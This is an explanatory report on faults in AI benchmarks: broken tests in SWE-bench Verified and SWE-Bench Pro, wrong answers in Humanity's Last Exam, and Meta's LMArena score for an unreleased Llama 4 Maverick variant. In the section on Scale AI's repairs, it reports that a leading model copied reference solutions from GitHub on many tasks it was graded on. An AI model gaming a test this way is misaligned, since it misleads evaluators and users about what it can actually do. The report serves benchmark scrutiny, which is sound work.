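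Some summaries left out one or both of the numbers behind the 59.4%. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), published the day after the announcement, included the 138 but not the 500, and named GPT-5.2 instead of o3 as the model that failed the tasks. Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified* included neither number. It dates the post to 27 April and adds that wrong fixes pass, which is not what the 59.4% counted. A reader's comment on Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, turned the figure into a "60% failure rate on remaining problems". Anyone who took 59.4% as a share of the whole benchmark would conclude that a perfect programmer could score only about 41%, half of what models were already scoring.

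If 82 tasks are impossible, the maximum score is 83.6%, just above the best score at the time. The true maximum also depends on the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit. Few of those can be impossible, since o3 solved them consistently, but o3 may have guessed or remembered details that the tests require but the task descriptions omit.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, examined all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They asked two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whether every reasonable fix would pass a task's tests, and flagged the task only if both answered no. They flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. Among tasks that earlier evidence had sorted into good and bad, this method flagged 89% of the bad ones and 4% of the good ones. Adjusting for these error rates puts the share of bad tasks at about 22.5%, but the error rates come from clear cases, and the models may do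 worse on doubtful ones.

The flags were concentrated among the harder tasks, where OpenAI had looked. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best public submissions had solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those submissions had solved. That 5% is barely above the false-alarm rate, so perhaps very few of the easiest tasks have overly strict tests.

They also had Claude loosen the tests of the flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 failed solutions, of which 61% now passed. Counting these as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of the top 30 submissions and change the rank of 28 of them. The ranks change because the submissions have similar scores and differ in which unstated details they happen to get right, whereas wrong answer keys often leave rankings unchanged. The gains are upper limits, because when Aggarwal and Hu forced Claude to loosen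 tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed solutions also passed, and many of those seem to have been incomplete.

OpenAI's February audit covered only tasks that o3 tended to fail, so it could not have revealed much about tests that are too lenient. Fifteen days later METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, published *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), which examined solutions that pass. Project maintainers decided whether they would accept the models' changes. With the original human fixes scaled to 100%, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 points below the automated score. Maintainers can reject working code for its style, so not all of this gap comes from lenient tests. Still, a Verified score can overstate how often a model's code is fit to use, even when it understates how often the model fixes the reported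 fault.

Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, its page of results for the test.

### A replacement that OpenAI had not yet audited

In the same post of 23 February, OpenAI advised developers to report scores on SWE-Bench Pro. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, had introduced that benchmark on 19 September 2025 to test longer and more realistic programming work (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*). At first, the best models solved less than a quarter of its tasks.

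Pro's tasks, like Verified's, come from the histories of software projects. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* describes using software to search a project's history for consecutive versions between which new tests go from failing to passing. Human experts then write a problem statement and a list of requirements, sometimes including the names that the new code should use. These additions are supposed to tell the model what the hidden tests check, but the tests are still the ones a programmer wrote for one particular change.

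OpenAI rejected Verified on two grounds, but before recommending Pro it had thoroughly checked the replacement on only one of them, contamination. Its contamination probe found fewer and milder cases in Pro than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI acknowledged that Pro was "not perfect", but audited its tasks only after recommending it.

| Date | Event | Days from OpenAI's recommendation of Pro |
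|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Scale AI publishes SWE-Bench Pro | −157 |
| By 31 December 2025 | A user reports that the task files leak solutions | −54 or earlier |
| 23 February 2026 | OpenAI recommends Pro | 0 |
| 24 February 2026 | An audit of 100 tasks appears on LessWrong | 1 |
| 26 May 2026 | Datacurve releases a rival test and an audit of Pro | 92 |
| Mid-June 2026 | Artificial Analysis drops Pro from its coding index | About 112 |
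| 8 July 2026 | OpenAI retracts its recommendation | 135 |
| October 2026 | Scale AI publishes a repaired version | 220 to 250 |

Other organisations followed OpenAI's advice to use SWE-Bench Pro. The software company Cognition tested its new model on Pro "following OpenAI's recommendation" (*An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*). The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, moved its public dashboard to Pro and announced the change in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

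### What outsiders reported before July

The first outside warning about SWE-Bench Pro came at least 54 days before OpenAI recommended it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), Scale AI's later account of the repairs, cites a 2025 report in the benchmark's GitHub repository. For some tasks, the files given to the model included later versions of the project, which contained the solution. Users had found the same leak in the original SWE-bench.

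The first public objection to OpenAI's recommendation of Pro came about a day later, in a LessWrong post by Gabor. He wrote that OpenAI had made its announcement the day before, which dates the post to 24 February. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, he had already audited the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 by showing Claude Opus 4.5 each task's instructions, solution and tests and asking it to rate how well the tests covered the task. He used a similar method on 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks and also looked for overly strict tests. He accepted OpenAI's criticism of Verified but called Pro much worse and asked developers not to switch to it.

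Many of the tests Gabor examined were too lenient. One task required a website to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address. Another task, from a program called flipt, rejects correct code because its tests predate a bug fix. An early version of the program's "is not one of" operator behaved like "is one of", and a model has to reproduce that bug to pass. Gabor also found that the lists of requirements often went far beyond what the tests checked.

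Datacurve measured both kinds of error in an audit three months later. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes the method. Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from Pro and 30 from its own benchmark, DeepSWE, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had an AI judge decide whether each solution worked. Pro's graders rejected 24% of the correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. The rates for DeepSWE were 1.1% and 0.3%.

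Datacurve released DeepSWE on the same day and stood to gain from the comparison. It also chose the judge, and its 900 runs per benchmark covered only 30 tasks, so a few faulty tasks could account for much of the 24%. That figure is a share of correct solutions and does not directly measure how many tasks are faulty. By 31 May, Kim (2026), an outsider, was checking DeepSWE's answer key in *Auditing DeepSWE* by running each reference solution through its task's own grader.

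In mid-June Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the firm did this because some models had copied the solution from a project's history. A user had reported that leak in Pro's repository at least five months earlier.

### The retraction of 8 July

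OpenAI announced its own findings in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to 8 July. An automated filter first compared the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents inspected the code, ran tests and studied how models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed a view before seeing the filter's analysis.

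The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarised this as about 30%. The Decoder describes one task from the OpenLibrary project that specified a single space in some text, while its hidden test required two.

The July percentages are shares of the whole benchmark, while OpenAI's February figure was a share of the tasks under review. Calculated the February way, the engineers' result would be 87% (249 of 286). As a share of each whole benchmark, the two audits found faults in at least 16% of Verified and roughly 30% of Pro. The difference may be partly due to method, since the July filter also checked for tests that were too lenient and the February audit did not. Neither audit included a full review of the tasks outside its sample.

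A high score on Pro was no evidence that its tasks were sound. The best score had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks had been impossible to pass, no model could have scored above 70%. A score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks. With 249 broken tasks, only 482 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. With 200 broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, since the engineers found them to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. On other broken tasks, the models may have guessed or remembered an unstated detail, or copied the answer.

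OpenAI also stood to gain from the retraction. According to The Decoder, its coding tool Codex with GPT-5.5 scored only 31 points on Pro and 64 to 84 on the other tests in Artificial Analysis's index. When Pro left the index, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, overtaking one of Anthropic's systems. But Aggarwal and Hu, who have no such stake, later flagged overly strict tests in 35% of Pro's tasks. They could not measure their false-alarm rate on Pro, so their figure supports OpenAI's estimate but does not confirm it exactly.

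### Why the outside warnings did not bring a faster retraction

OpenAI said such faults had recently become easier to find because better models can inspect tasks in depth and at scale. This explains well why OpenAI could do in 2026 what would have taken far more work in 2024, but it explains much less of the 135 days. Gabor had used a Claude model to audit 100 tasks and finished a day after the recommendation, and OpenAI was using models of the same generation in its contamination probe that month.

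Scale AI's own review flagged 200 tasks and gives an idea of how much finding the faults depended on better models. Dan and colleagues first had an AI agent compare each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, without running any code. This step, with a human auditor checking the results, flagged 161 tasks. They then ran strong coding agents on every task and looked for reasonable solutions that the tests had rejected, which flagged 39 more. Only these 39, about one in five, needed an agent good enough to write a solution that exposed the fault.

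The work was also manageable. Scale AI's 23 engineers spent a total of 404 hours checking the flagged tasks, or about ten weeks of one person's time. OpenAI's July review took more labor, with five engineers checking each of 286 tasks, and some of the 135 days must have gone into that review. OpenAI did not say when it started the review or mention Gabor's or Datacurve's audit, so it is unclear whether either audit prompted the review.

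Corrections were probably slower because OpenAI had recommended the benchmark but only Scale AI could repair it. A commenter under Gabor's post described an audit of the entire set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or narrow tests. The commenter had raised this in Scale AI's repository and received no reply. The commenter didn't say when, so it may have been after OpenAI's retraction.

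Scale AI did respond to some problems. According to the notes in its public repository, *SWE-bench_Pro-os*, on 7 January it repaired tasks that took too long to grade, and on 9 February it removed outdated tests, some of which worked only in 2025. Those faults show up as soon as somebody runs the benchmark. But when a test requires a name that the task doesn't state, the failure looks just like a model's mistake, so a maintainer has to read the task to find the fault.

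The warnings were also easy to discount. One was a forum post by an individual who had relied on an AI model's judgement, and another came from a competitor. OpenAI could have answered both by checking a few dozen tasks, or by adding a note to its recommendation while it investigated. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), an essay accepted by the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, proposes that every leaderboard have an audit trail, with audit results, leakage checks, the hidden requirements in the tests and a separate score on any cleaner subset. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to audit Pro before recommending it to other developers.

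### Scale AI's repaired version

Scale AI answered in detail in October 2026, between 85 and 115 days after the retraction. Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and removed 89, leaving 642.

| Main defect | Repaired | Removed | Share of the 731 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 | 19.3% |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | 2.1% |
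| Instructions give away the solution or tests | 18 | 4 | 3.0% |
| Tests miss part of the task or check incidental details | 1 | 33 | 4.7% |
| Fault in the grading software or environment | 228 | 19 | 33.8% |
| Other | 15 | 6 | 2.9% |
| Total | 391 | 89 | 65.7% |

Many of the changes in the largest group only stopped the grader from running irrelevant tests, which could make it time out or run out of memory, so reading the total as "two thirds of SWE-Bench Pro was broken" would be as misleading as the 59.4%. The first four rows, which concern the instructions and the tests, add up to 212 tasks, or 29.0%. That is very close to OpenAI's estimate of 30%, even though it comes from the party with the most reason to dispute that estimate. However, the categories differ somewhat, and the two lists may not contain the same tasks.

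To repair a task's instructions, an engineer added the missing requirement and left the tests unchanged. A colleague who had seen neither the original task nor its solution then had to solve the task from the new instructions. One task was to scan the applications on a Mac. Its hidden test required the name "Sample", but models that followed the instructions reported "Sample.app". No model had solved this task, but all five systems in the comparison solved it once an engineer added the requirement to omit ".app".

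That task was typical. Dan and colleagues looked at 27 tasks with repaired instructions, including 18 that every earlier system had failed. After the repair, all the leading systems solved 15 of those 18. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 now solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks, so the repaired benchmark can no longer separate the strongest models.

Scale AI also had to stop models from looking up the answers. In an earlier round of its review, one leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved only 237 of them once Scale AI blocked the site. The new version cuts off internet access while the model works and grades its changes on a fresh copy of the code. But the projects and their fixes were public before the developers trained these models, so some of the 99.4% may still come from memory.

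## Humanity's Last Exam: wrong answers found after release

The answer key to Humanity's Last Exam is public, like the SWE-bench tests, but checking it takes specialists in more than 100 subjects. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) presented the exam as a successor to tests such as MMLU, on which leading models already scored above 90%. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI ran the project. Phan and colleagues released 3,000 questions on 23 January 2025, and the models of the time answered fewer than 10% correctly.

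Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, most of them active researchers or professors. According to Scale AI, the organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and a chance to be a co-author of the paper. Each question has one short, fixed answer. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail muscles supports.

According to Scale AI's leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the organisers first put each submitted question to several leading models and kept it only if the models got it wrong or, for multiple choice, did no better than guessing. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then chose among those, but they did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

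### Why the filter gathers wrong answers

As with FrontierMath, a model can fail a question because the question is hard or because its stored answer is wrong. The filter did not distinguish between these cases, so it kept both kinds of question.

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of them (5%) have wrong stored answers. The real filter passed 13,000 of 70,000 submissions, or about 186 in every 1,000. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions would pass, because a model could match the stored answer only by making the same mistake as the contributor. About 50 of the 186 remaining questions would then have wrong answers, which raises the error rate from 5% to about 27%.

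This filter could multiply the share of wrong answers by up to 5.4, which is one divided by its pass rate. The true multiple is probably lower, because models share some common human mistakes. If it were 5.4, and the human reviewers then discarded faulty and sound questions in equal proportion, a final error rate of 15% would require mistakes in only about 3% of the submissions.

Filtering with better models leaves a higher proportion of faulty questions. If the models in the example had answered 99% of the sound questions correctly, only about ten sound questions would have remained with the 50 faulty ones. Contributors would also have had little reason to suspect a mistake, because a question that every model got wrong looked like a candidate for a prize.

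### The organisers' own repairs

The organisers expected some errors. In February 2025, within weeks of the exam's release, they offered rewards for reports of serious ones and confirmed that they were already cleaning the exam, but they did not estimate how many errors there were.

The rules of the reward programme may have delayed public warnings by giving participants a financial reason not to publicise wrong answers. Scale AI required them to report errors through a private form and disqualified anyone who posted errors elsewhere. It promised to publish a list of the reported errors itself.

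| Date | Event | Days from release |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2025 | Release of the exam | 0 |
| 21 March 2025 | End of the reward programme | 57 |
| 3 April 2025 | Cut to 2,500 questions | 70 |
| By 24 July 2025 | FutureHouse's check of chemistry and biology | 182 |
| By 20 September 2025 | The organisers' reply, in a revised paper | 240 |
| February 2026 | HLE-Verified | 374 to 401 |

On 3 April the organisers removed every question in which participants had correctly reported an error, along with questions that were easy to look up. To find the easily looked-up questions, they searched for ones that a model answered correctly only with a search tool, then checked each by hand. They replaced some of the removed questions with others from a reserve pool. Models scored about the same on the new version.

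Removing searchable questions makes sense in a test of knowledge, but it has the same side effect as the first filter. When a model finds the stored answer by searching, published sources probably support that answer, so some of the questions removed in April were among those with the best-supported answers.

### The FutureHouse check

*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse compared the answers to 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with published research. FutureHouse used independent experts and Crow, one of the AI tools it builds to search the scientific literature. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% or so were "nuanced", meaning the verdict depended on how one read the question.

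The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives the more exact figure of 29%, which is about 93 questions, or less than 4% of the exam's 2,500. The check did not cover mathematics, physics or the humanities, so 29% is not an error rate for the whole exam. Sampling error in a check of this size is a few percentage points, whereas counting the nuanced group as faulty would raise the rate to about half.

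One question in the check asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in a particular year. The answer depends on whether one counts oganesson, an element that exists only as a few atoms made in laboratories. FutureHouse's reviewers regarded such items as trivia or "gotcha" questions and blamed the selection process for them. Along with their criticism, they released the first replacement dataset, HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set containing only questions that had passed both Crow and the human experts.

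### The organisers' reply

Phan and colleagues responded within about two months in a revised version of their paper. They estimated that experts disagreed with the stored answer on 15.4% of the public questions. In their own review of a subset covering biology, chemistry and health, they estimated the rate at about 18%.

They attributed much of the difference from FutureHouse's figure to the number of reviewers. In their review, one expert sometimes knew of an old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed, which led them to accept the stored answer. If a single dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the rate would have been 25% instead of 18%. That accounts for 7 of the 11 percentage points between the two results, although the reviews did not cover exactly the same questions.

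Phan and colleagues also argued that searching the literature is the wrong way to check some questions. Some draw on a contributor's laboratory experience, which may never have been published. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, so a reviewer who looks for a perfect answer will reject a usable question.

The second point is fair. The first is harder to accept for this exam, because a filter that keeps questions models get wrong will keep mistakes as well as unpublished expertise. If nothing in print supports an answer, a reader has to trust the contributor, and the organisers had given their reviewers little time to check. In their reply, the organisers still conceded a substantial error rate, though they described it as disagreement. They also promised HLE-Rolling, a separate version that they would keep updating with corrections and new questions.

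### HLE-Verified

In February 2026, Zhai and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba published a two-stage review of all 2,500 questions. In the first stage, outside experts judged the question, the answer and the written solution separately. Several models also made eight attempts at each question, which showed where they persistently disagreed with the stored answer. In the second, the team's own experts approved a question only when there was positive evidence that it and its answer were sound, and 668 questions passed.

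In the second stage, two expert teams independently proposed repairs to questions that seemed fixable, and a final group of experts chose between the proposals or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions, and the other 689 remained uncertain.

Only 27% of the exam passed unchanged, but this does not mean the other 73% was wrong. Many revisions corrected only the written solution, which does not affect a model's score. The second stage also covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so doubtful humanities questions generally went into the uncertain group.

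The review's effect on scores gives a better idea of how many questions or answers changed. Zhai and colleagues tested eight models and gave detailed results for seven of them, using text-only questions:

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, repaired | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
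| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The "changed" columns cover only items whose question or answer the team edited. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on those items and 10 points on the whole exam. If its score on the other items stayed the same, the edited items make up about 26% of the exam (10 divided by 38). The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, 24% for Qwen3-Max and 29% for DeepSeek-V3.2, so the team edited roughly a quarter of the text-only items.

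The table also offers some evidence of the selection effect. If a question entered the exam because its stored answer was wrong, it should be fairly easy once someone corrects the answer. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 43% on the repaired questions and, by the same arithmetic, about 24% on all the others. GPT-5.2 scored 52% and 40%. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model, scored almost the same on both groups.

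There are other possible explanations. The unchanged questions include many from the uncertain group, where undiscovered errors would lower scores. Models also helped to find faults and suggest repairs, so the corrections may favour answers that models already tended to give, although human experts made the final decisions. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, also had an interest in the results, but Qwen3-Max gained about as much as its rivals and the order of the models did not change.

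The repair also affected a second finding from the exam's launch. The organisers had asked models how confident they were, and took high confidence with low accuracy as strong evidence that models invent answers. But when a stored answer is wrong, a model that is confident and correct looks overconfident. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 63 to 28. On the whole exam it fell only from 45 to 36, so faulty questions explain some, but not most, of the overconfidence.

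### Wrong, ambiguous or contested

The different error rates partly reflect different definitions of an error.

| Review | Questions covered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Whole public exam | Experts disagreed with the answer | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagreed after several reviews | about 18% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | One expert disagreed | 25% |
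| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Published research contradicted the answer | about 29% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Text-only questions in all subjects | The team changed the question or answer | about 26%, calculated from the scores |

Some of the errors are beyond reasonable dispute. Zhai and colleagues describe a mathematics question whose stored formula gave wrong results when they checked small cases. In a medical question, the stored answer put the cause of a complete oculomotor palsy (paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements) in the wrong part of the brain. A careful specialist with more than five minutes could have caught either error.

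Other questions had no correct answer as written. In one chemistry problem, the molecular masses could not add up to the stated total, so the team had to correct the constants before anyone could solve it. A model's failure on such a question is not evidence about its knowledge of chemistry.

The hardest cases are those where both answers can be defended. One question was about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. It asked what share of the draft would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The stored answer was less than 100%, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which follows from the mathematics. An engineer who had run the test might still prefer the original answer, which reflects the kind of practical knowledge the exam's organisers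 wanted to include. The question needed to specify whether it was about theory or actual hardware.

Reviewers can settle such disputes more often in some subjects than in others. Among the questions that failed the first stage of the Alibaba review, the team judged 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of the biology and medicine answers to be wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, it could not decide whether roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of these answers were correct. Any single error rate for the exam therefore depends heavily on how a reviewer counts the undecided questions.

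### What readers saw after July 2025

Most of the 2025 launch announcements that Baack and colleagues found citing the exam came after FutureHouse's check, but it is not known how many warned of the errors.

Two public reference pages left out the warning. Scale AI updated its leaderboard on 7 August 2025, two weeks after the FutureHouse result became public, but the page still called the questions "precise and unambiguous" and did not mention FutureHouse's check. An undated description by Epoch AI makes a stronger claim, that all the questions have "unambiguous, verifiable answers".

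## Llama 4 Maverick: a leaderboard score from a model that was not released

FrontierMath, the SWE-bench benchmarks and Humanity's Last Exam all depend on stored answers or software tests, which can be wrong. LMArena, a public website, instead ranks AI models by asking visitors which of two answers they prefer. When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, it quoted a high LMArena rating. The votes were real, but they were for a version of Maverick that Meta did not release.

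### How votes become a rating

LMArena opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. By May 2025 it had collected more than 3 million votes on over 400 models, according to a policy it published that month (LMArena, 2025). A visitor types a prompt, and two models answer it with their names hidden. The visitor votes for one answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), an analysis of the votes, counts a tie as half a win for each model and leaves out votes that marked both as bad.

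A model's share of wins depends on which opponents it happened to meet, so LMArena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each AI model one number, chosen so that the gaps between the numbers fit the recorded votes as closely as possible. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) notes that the site originally used the Elo system from chess. Many people still call the ratings Elo scores.

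If A and B stand for the ratings of two models, the chance that a visitor prefers the first is, in the form that realcwl (2024), in *you dont know lmsys*, gives:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

For a model rated 1417 against one rated 1317, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Since 10 to that power is about 0.56, the first model should win 1/1.56 of the votes, or 64%. It should beat a third model, rated 1217, 76% of the time, and the method predicts this even if voters have never compared the two. A small gap predicts a nearly even split. In August 2024 realcwl calculated that a Google model would beat an OpenAI model 51.87% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 13 points.

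LMArena scales its ratings to resemble chess ratings, which LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls "a purely cosmetic transformation". Only the differences between ratings are informative, so a rating of 1417 means nothing without the other models' ratings.

The ratings also reflect which answers visitors like, and those are not always the correct ones. If visitors prefer long, cheerful, neatly formatted answers, a developer can raise a model's rating by training it to write that way.

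### The wording of the announcement

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) says in its opening list of takeaways that Maverick has the best ratio of performance to cost in its class, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, used the same words in his launch statement. Two items later in the list, Meta invited readers to download Maverick that day.

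The caveat was there from the start, so its lag was zero days. But it was only a phrase, and Meta did not explain that people who downloaded Maverick would get a different model. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* likewise says that Meta had correctly labelled the tested version "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" but had not told readers that the result did not apply to the freely available one. The word "experimental" was a weak warning on LMArena, where Google had listed models with "Exp" in their names for months. A reader could easily have taken it to mean an early version of the same model.

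In the same sentence, Meta also made a claim about value for money. The performance it cited came from a version that nobody could download, so a customer comparing prices could not buy what Meta described.

The rating put Maverick second on the leaderboard, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o. The ranking impressed people who follow such results closely. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) quotes Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, who said he was kicking himself for not reading the small print. He called the score "completely worthless" to him because he couldn't use the model that had received it.

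### The first week

| Date | Event | Days from the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April 2025 | Meta gives a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" | 0 |
| By 7 April 2025 | Reports that the released model is different; a reply from Meta | 2 |
| 7–8 April 2025 | LMArena criticises Meta and releases over 2,000 votes | 2–3 |
| By 11 April 2025 | The released model appears in 32nd place | 6 |
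| By 30 April 2025 | *The Leaderboard Illusion*, on private testing | 25 |
| 27 May 2025 | LMArena's revised policy | 52 |
| 2 January 2026 | Yann LeCun says that results were "fudged" | 272 |
| By 30 April 2026 | A rule that some tested and released models must be identical | 390 |

TechCrunch was the first outlet to report the difference, according to The Verge. It had found in Meta's own materials that the version sent to LMArena was "optimized for conversationality." Meanwhile, testers had noticed that the Maverick they could use performed differently from the one on the leaderboard. They could make that comparison within hours because Meta had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

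Meta's spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, replied by 7 April that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was a chat-optimised version that "also performs well on LMArena". Gabriel added that Meta had now released its open version. Meta had therefore confirmed that there were two versions at most two days after the launch. Gabriel did not comment on whether the announcement had been misleading.

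LMArena was more direct, writing in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the listed model had been customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena promised to add the released version to the leaderboard, change its policy and publish more than 2,000 of the head-to-head votes. The Verge pointed out that Meta had not broken an explicit rule.

The published votes included the prompts and both answers, so outsiders could read what visitors had preferred. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

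By 11 April the released model was on the leaderboard, in 32nd place. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the older models above it. The drop of thirty places needs careful interpretation. The Decoder, which found the model still in 32nd place on 12 April, stressed that many neighbouring models were only marginally apart and that some older systems ranked above much more widely used ones.

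Formatting alone may not explain the drop. LMArena also offers a ranking with "style control", which adjusts the ratings for features such as the length and layout of answers. With that adjustment, the experimental version fell only from second to fifth. If the adjustment removed all the effects of style, the experimental version would still be one of the best models on the site, far above the one Meta released. Either the tuning for chat had changed more than style, or visitors were responding to things the adjustment doesn't measure, such as a friendly tone. The published votes could help show which explanation is right, but 2,000 is a small sample for that.

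LMArena published the corrected figure six days after Meta's announcement. In June 2026, the announcement still gave the 1417 score in the same sentence, with no note about the other version. In August 2026, the benchmark table on Meta's *Llama 4* product page had no LMArena rating.

Nobody outside Meta could rerun the model behind the leaderboard score, because Meta had not released its weights. The issue in the later launch of GPT-6 Astra was the developer's harness, which a customer can copy.

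### A different accusation: training on the tests

In the days after the launch, a rumour spread that Meta had trained the Llama 4 models on benchmark test sets. This would have been contamination, but it has little to do with the LMArena score of 1417, because LMArena's visitors constantly write new prompts and there is no fixed list of questions to memorise. Contamination is also a separate problem from testing one version of a model and releasing another, since either can happen without the other.

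Al-Dahle denied the rumour on Monday 7 April, according to TechCrunch's report as quoted in Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks*. He wrote that it was "simply not true and we would never do that". He blamed the uneven quality users saw on the companies hosting the models, which needed several days to get their set-ups working properly.

Some of the early low scores were unfair to Meta. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had been marking multiple-choice answers wrong when the model phrased them as "The best answer is A". The firm began accepting that wording within four days of the launch. This raised its overall score for Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model than Maverick, from 36 to 43, and Maverick's from 49 to 50.

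That fault, however, was in the grader and is unrelated to Meta's training data. Outsiders could compare the two versions by putting the released model on the leaderboard, but they had no way to inspect the training data, so the only support for Al-Dahle's denial is still his word. The rumour has even less support, since nobody published evidence that Meta had trained on a test set.

### LeCun's remark

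In a Financial Times interview published on 2 January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said the results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes his remarks and comments that this had come out almost immediately after the release.

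In April 2025 the public learned about only one benchmark, LMArena, and Meta had at least mentioned the other version there. LeCun spoke of benchmarks in the plural. If he was right, other scores in the launch post may also have come from different versions, and perhaps no single model could have achieved all of them. This would be a larger problem than the LMArena rating, because Meta's tables list each model's results in one column, as if they all came from the same version.

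In the remarks The Decoder reports, LeCun did not identify the benchmarks or the versions. He had also said that he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he was probably relying on what colleagues had told him. Nor was he neutral, since he regards large language models as a dead end on the way to superintelligence, had fallen out with Meta over its direction, and was starting a business to build something else.

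Still, he was well placed to hear what had gone wrong. According to LeCun, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI group. An employee who planned to stay would have had good reason to keep quiet about that, which may be why he made the remark only after 272 days. It is the first public statement by a senior Meta insider that the problem went beyond LMArena, but it isn't an acknowledgement by Meta.

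Outside tests suggest that the released Maverick performed respectably on ordinary benchmarks. Artificial Analysis combined seven of them and placed it ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and behind a DeepSeek model. Meta's other scores are therefore unlikely to have been wildly inflated, but some could still have been a few points too high.

### Twenty-seven private versions

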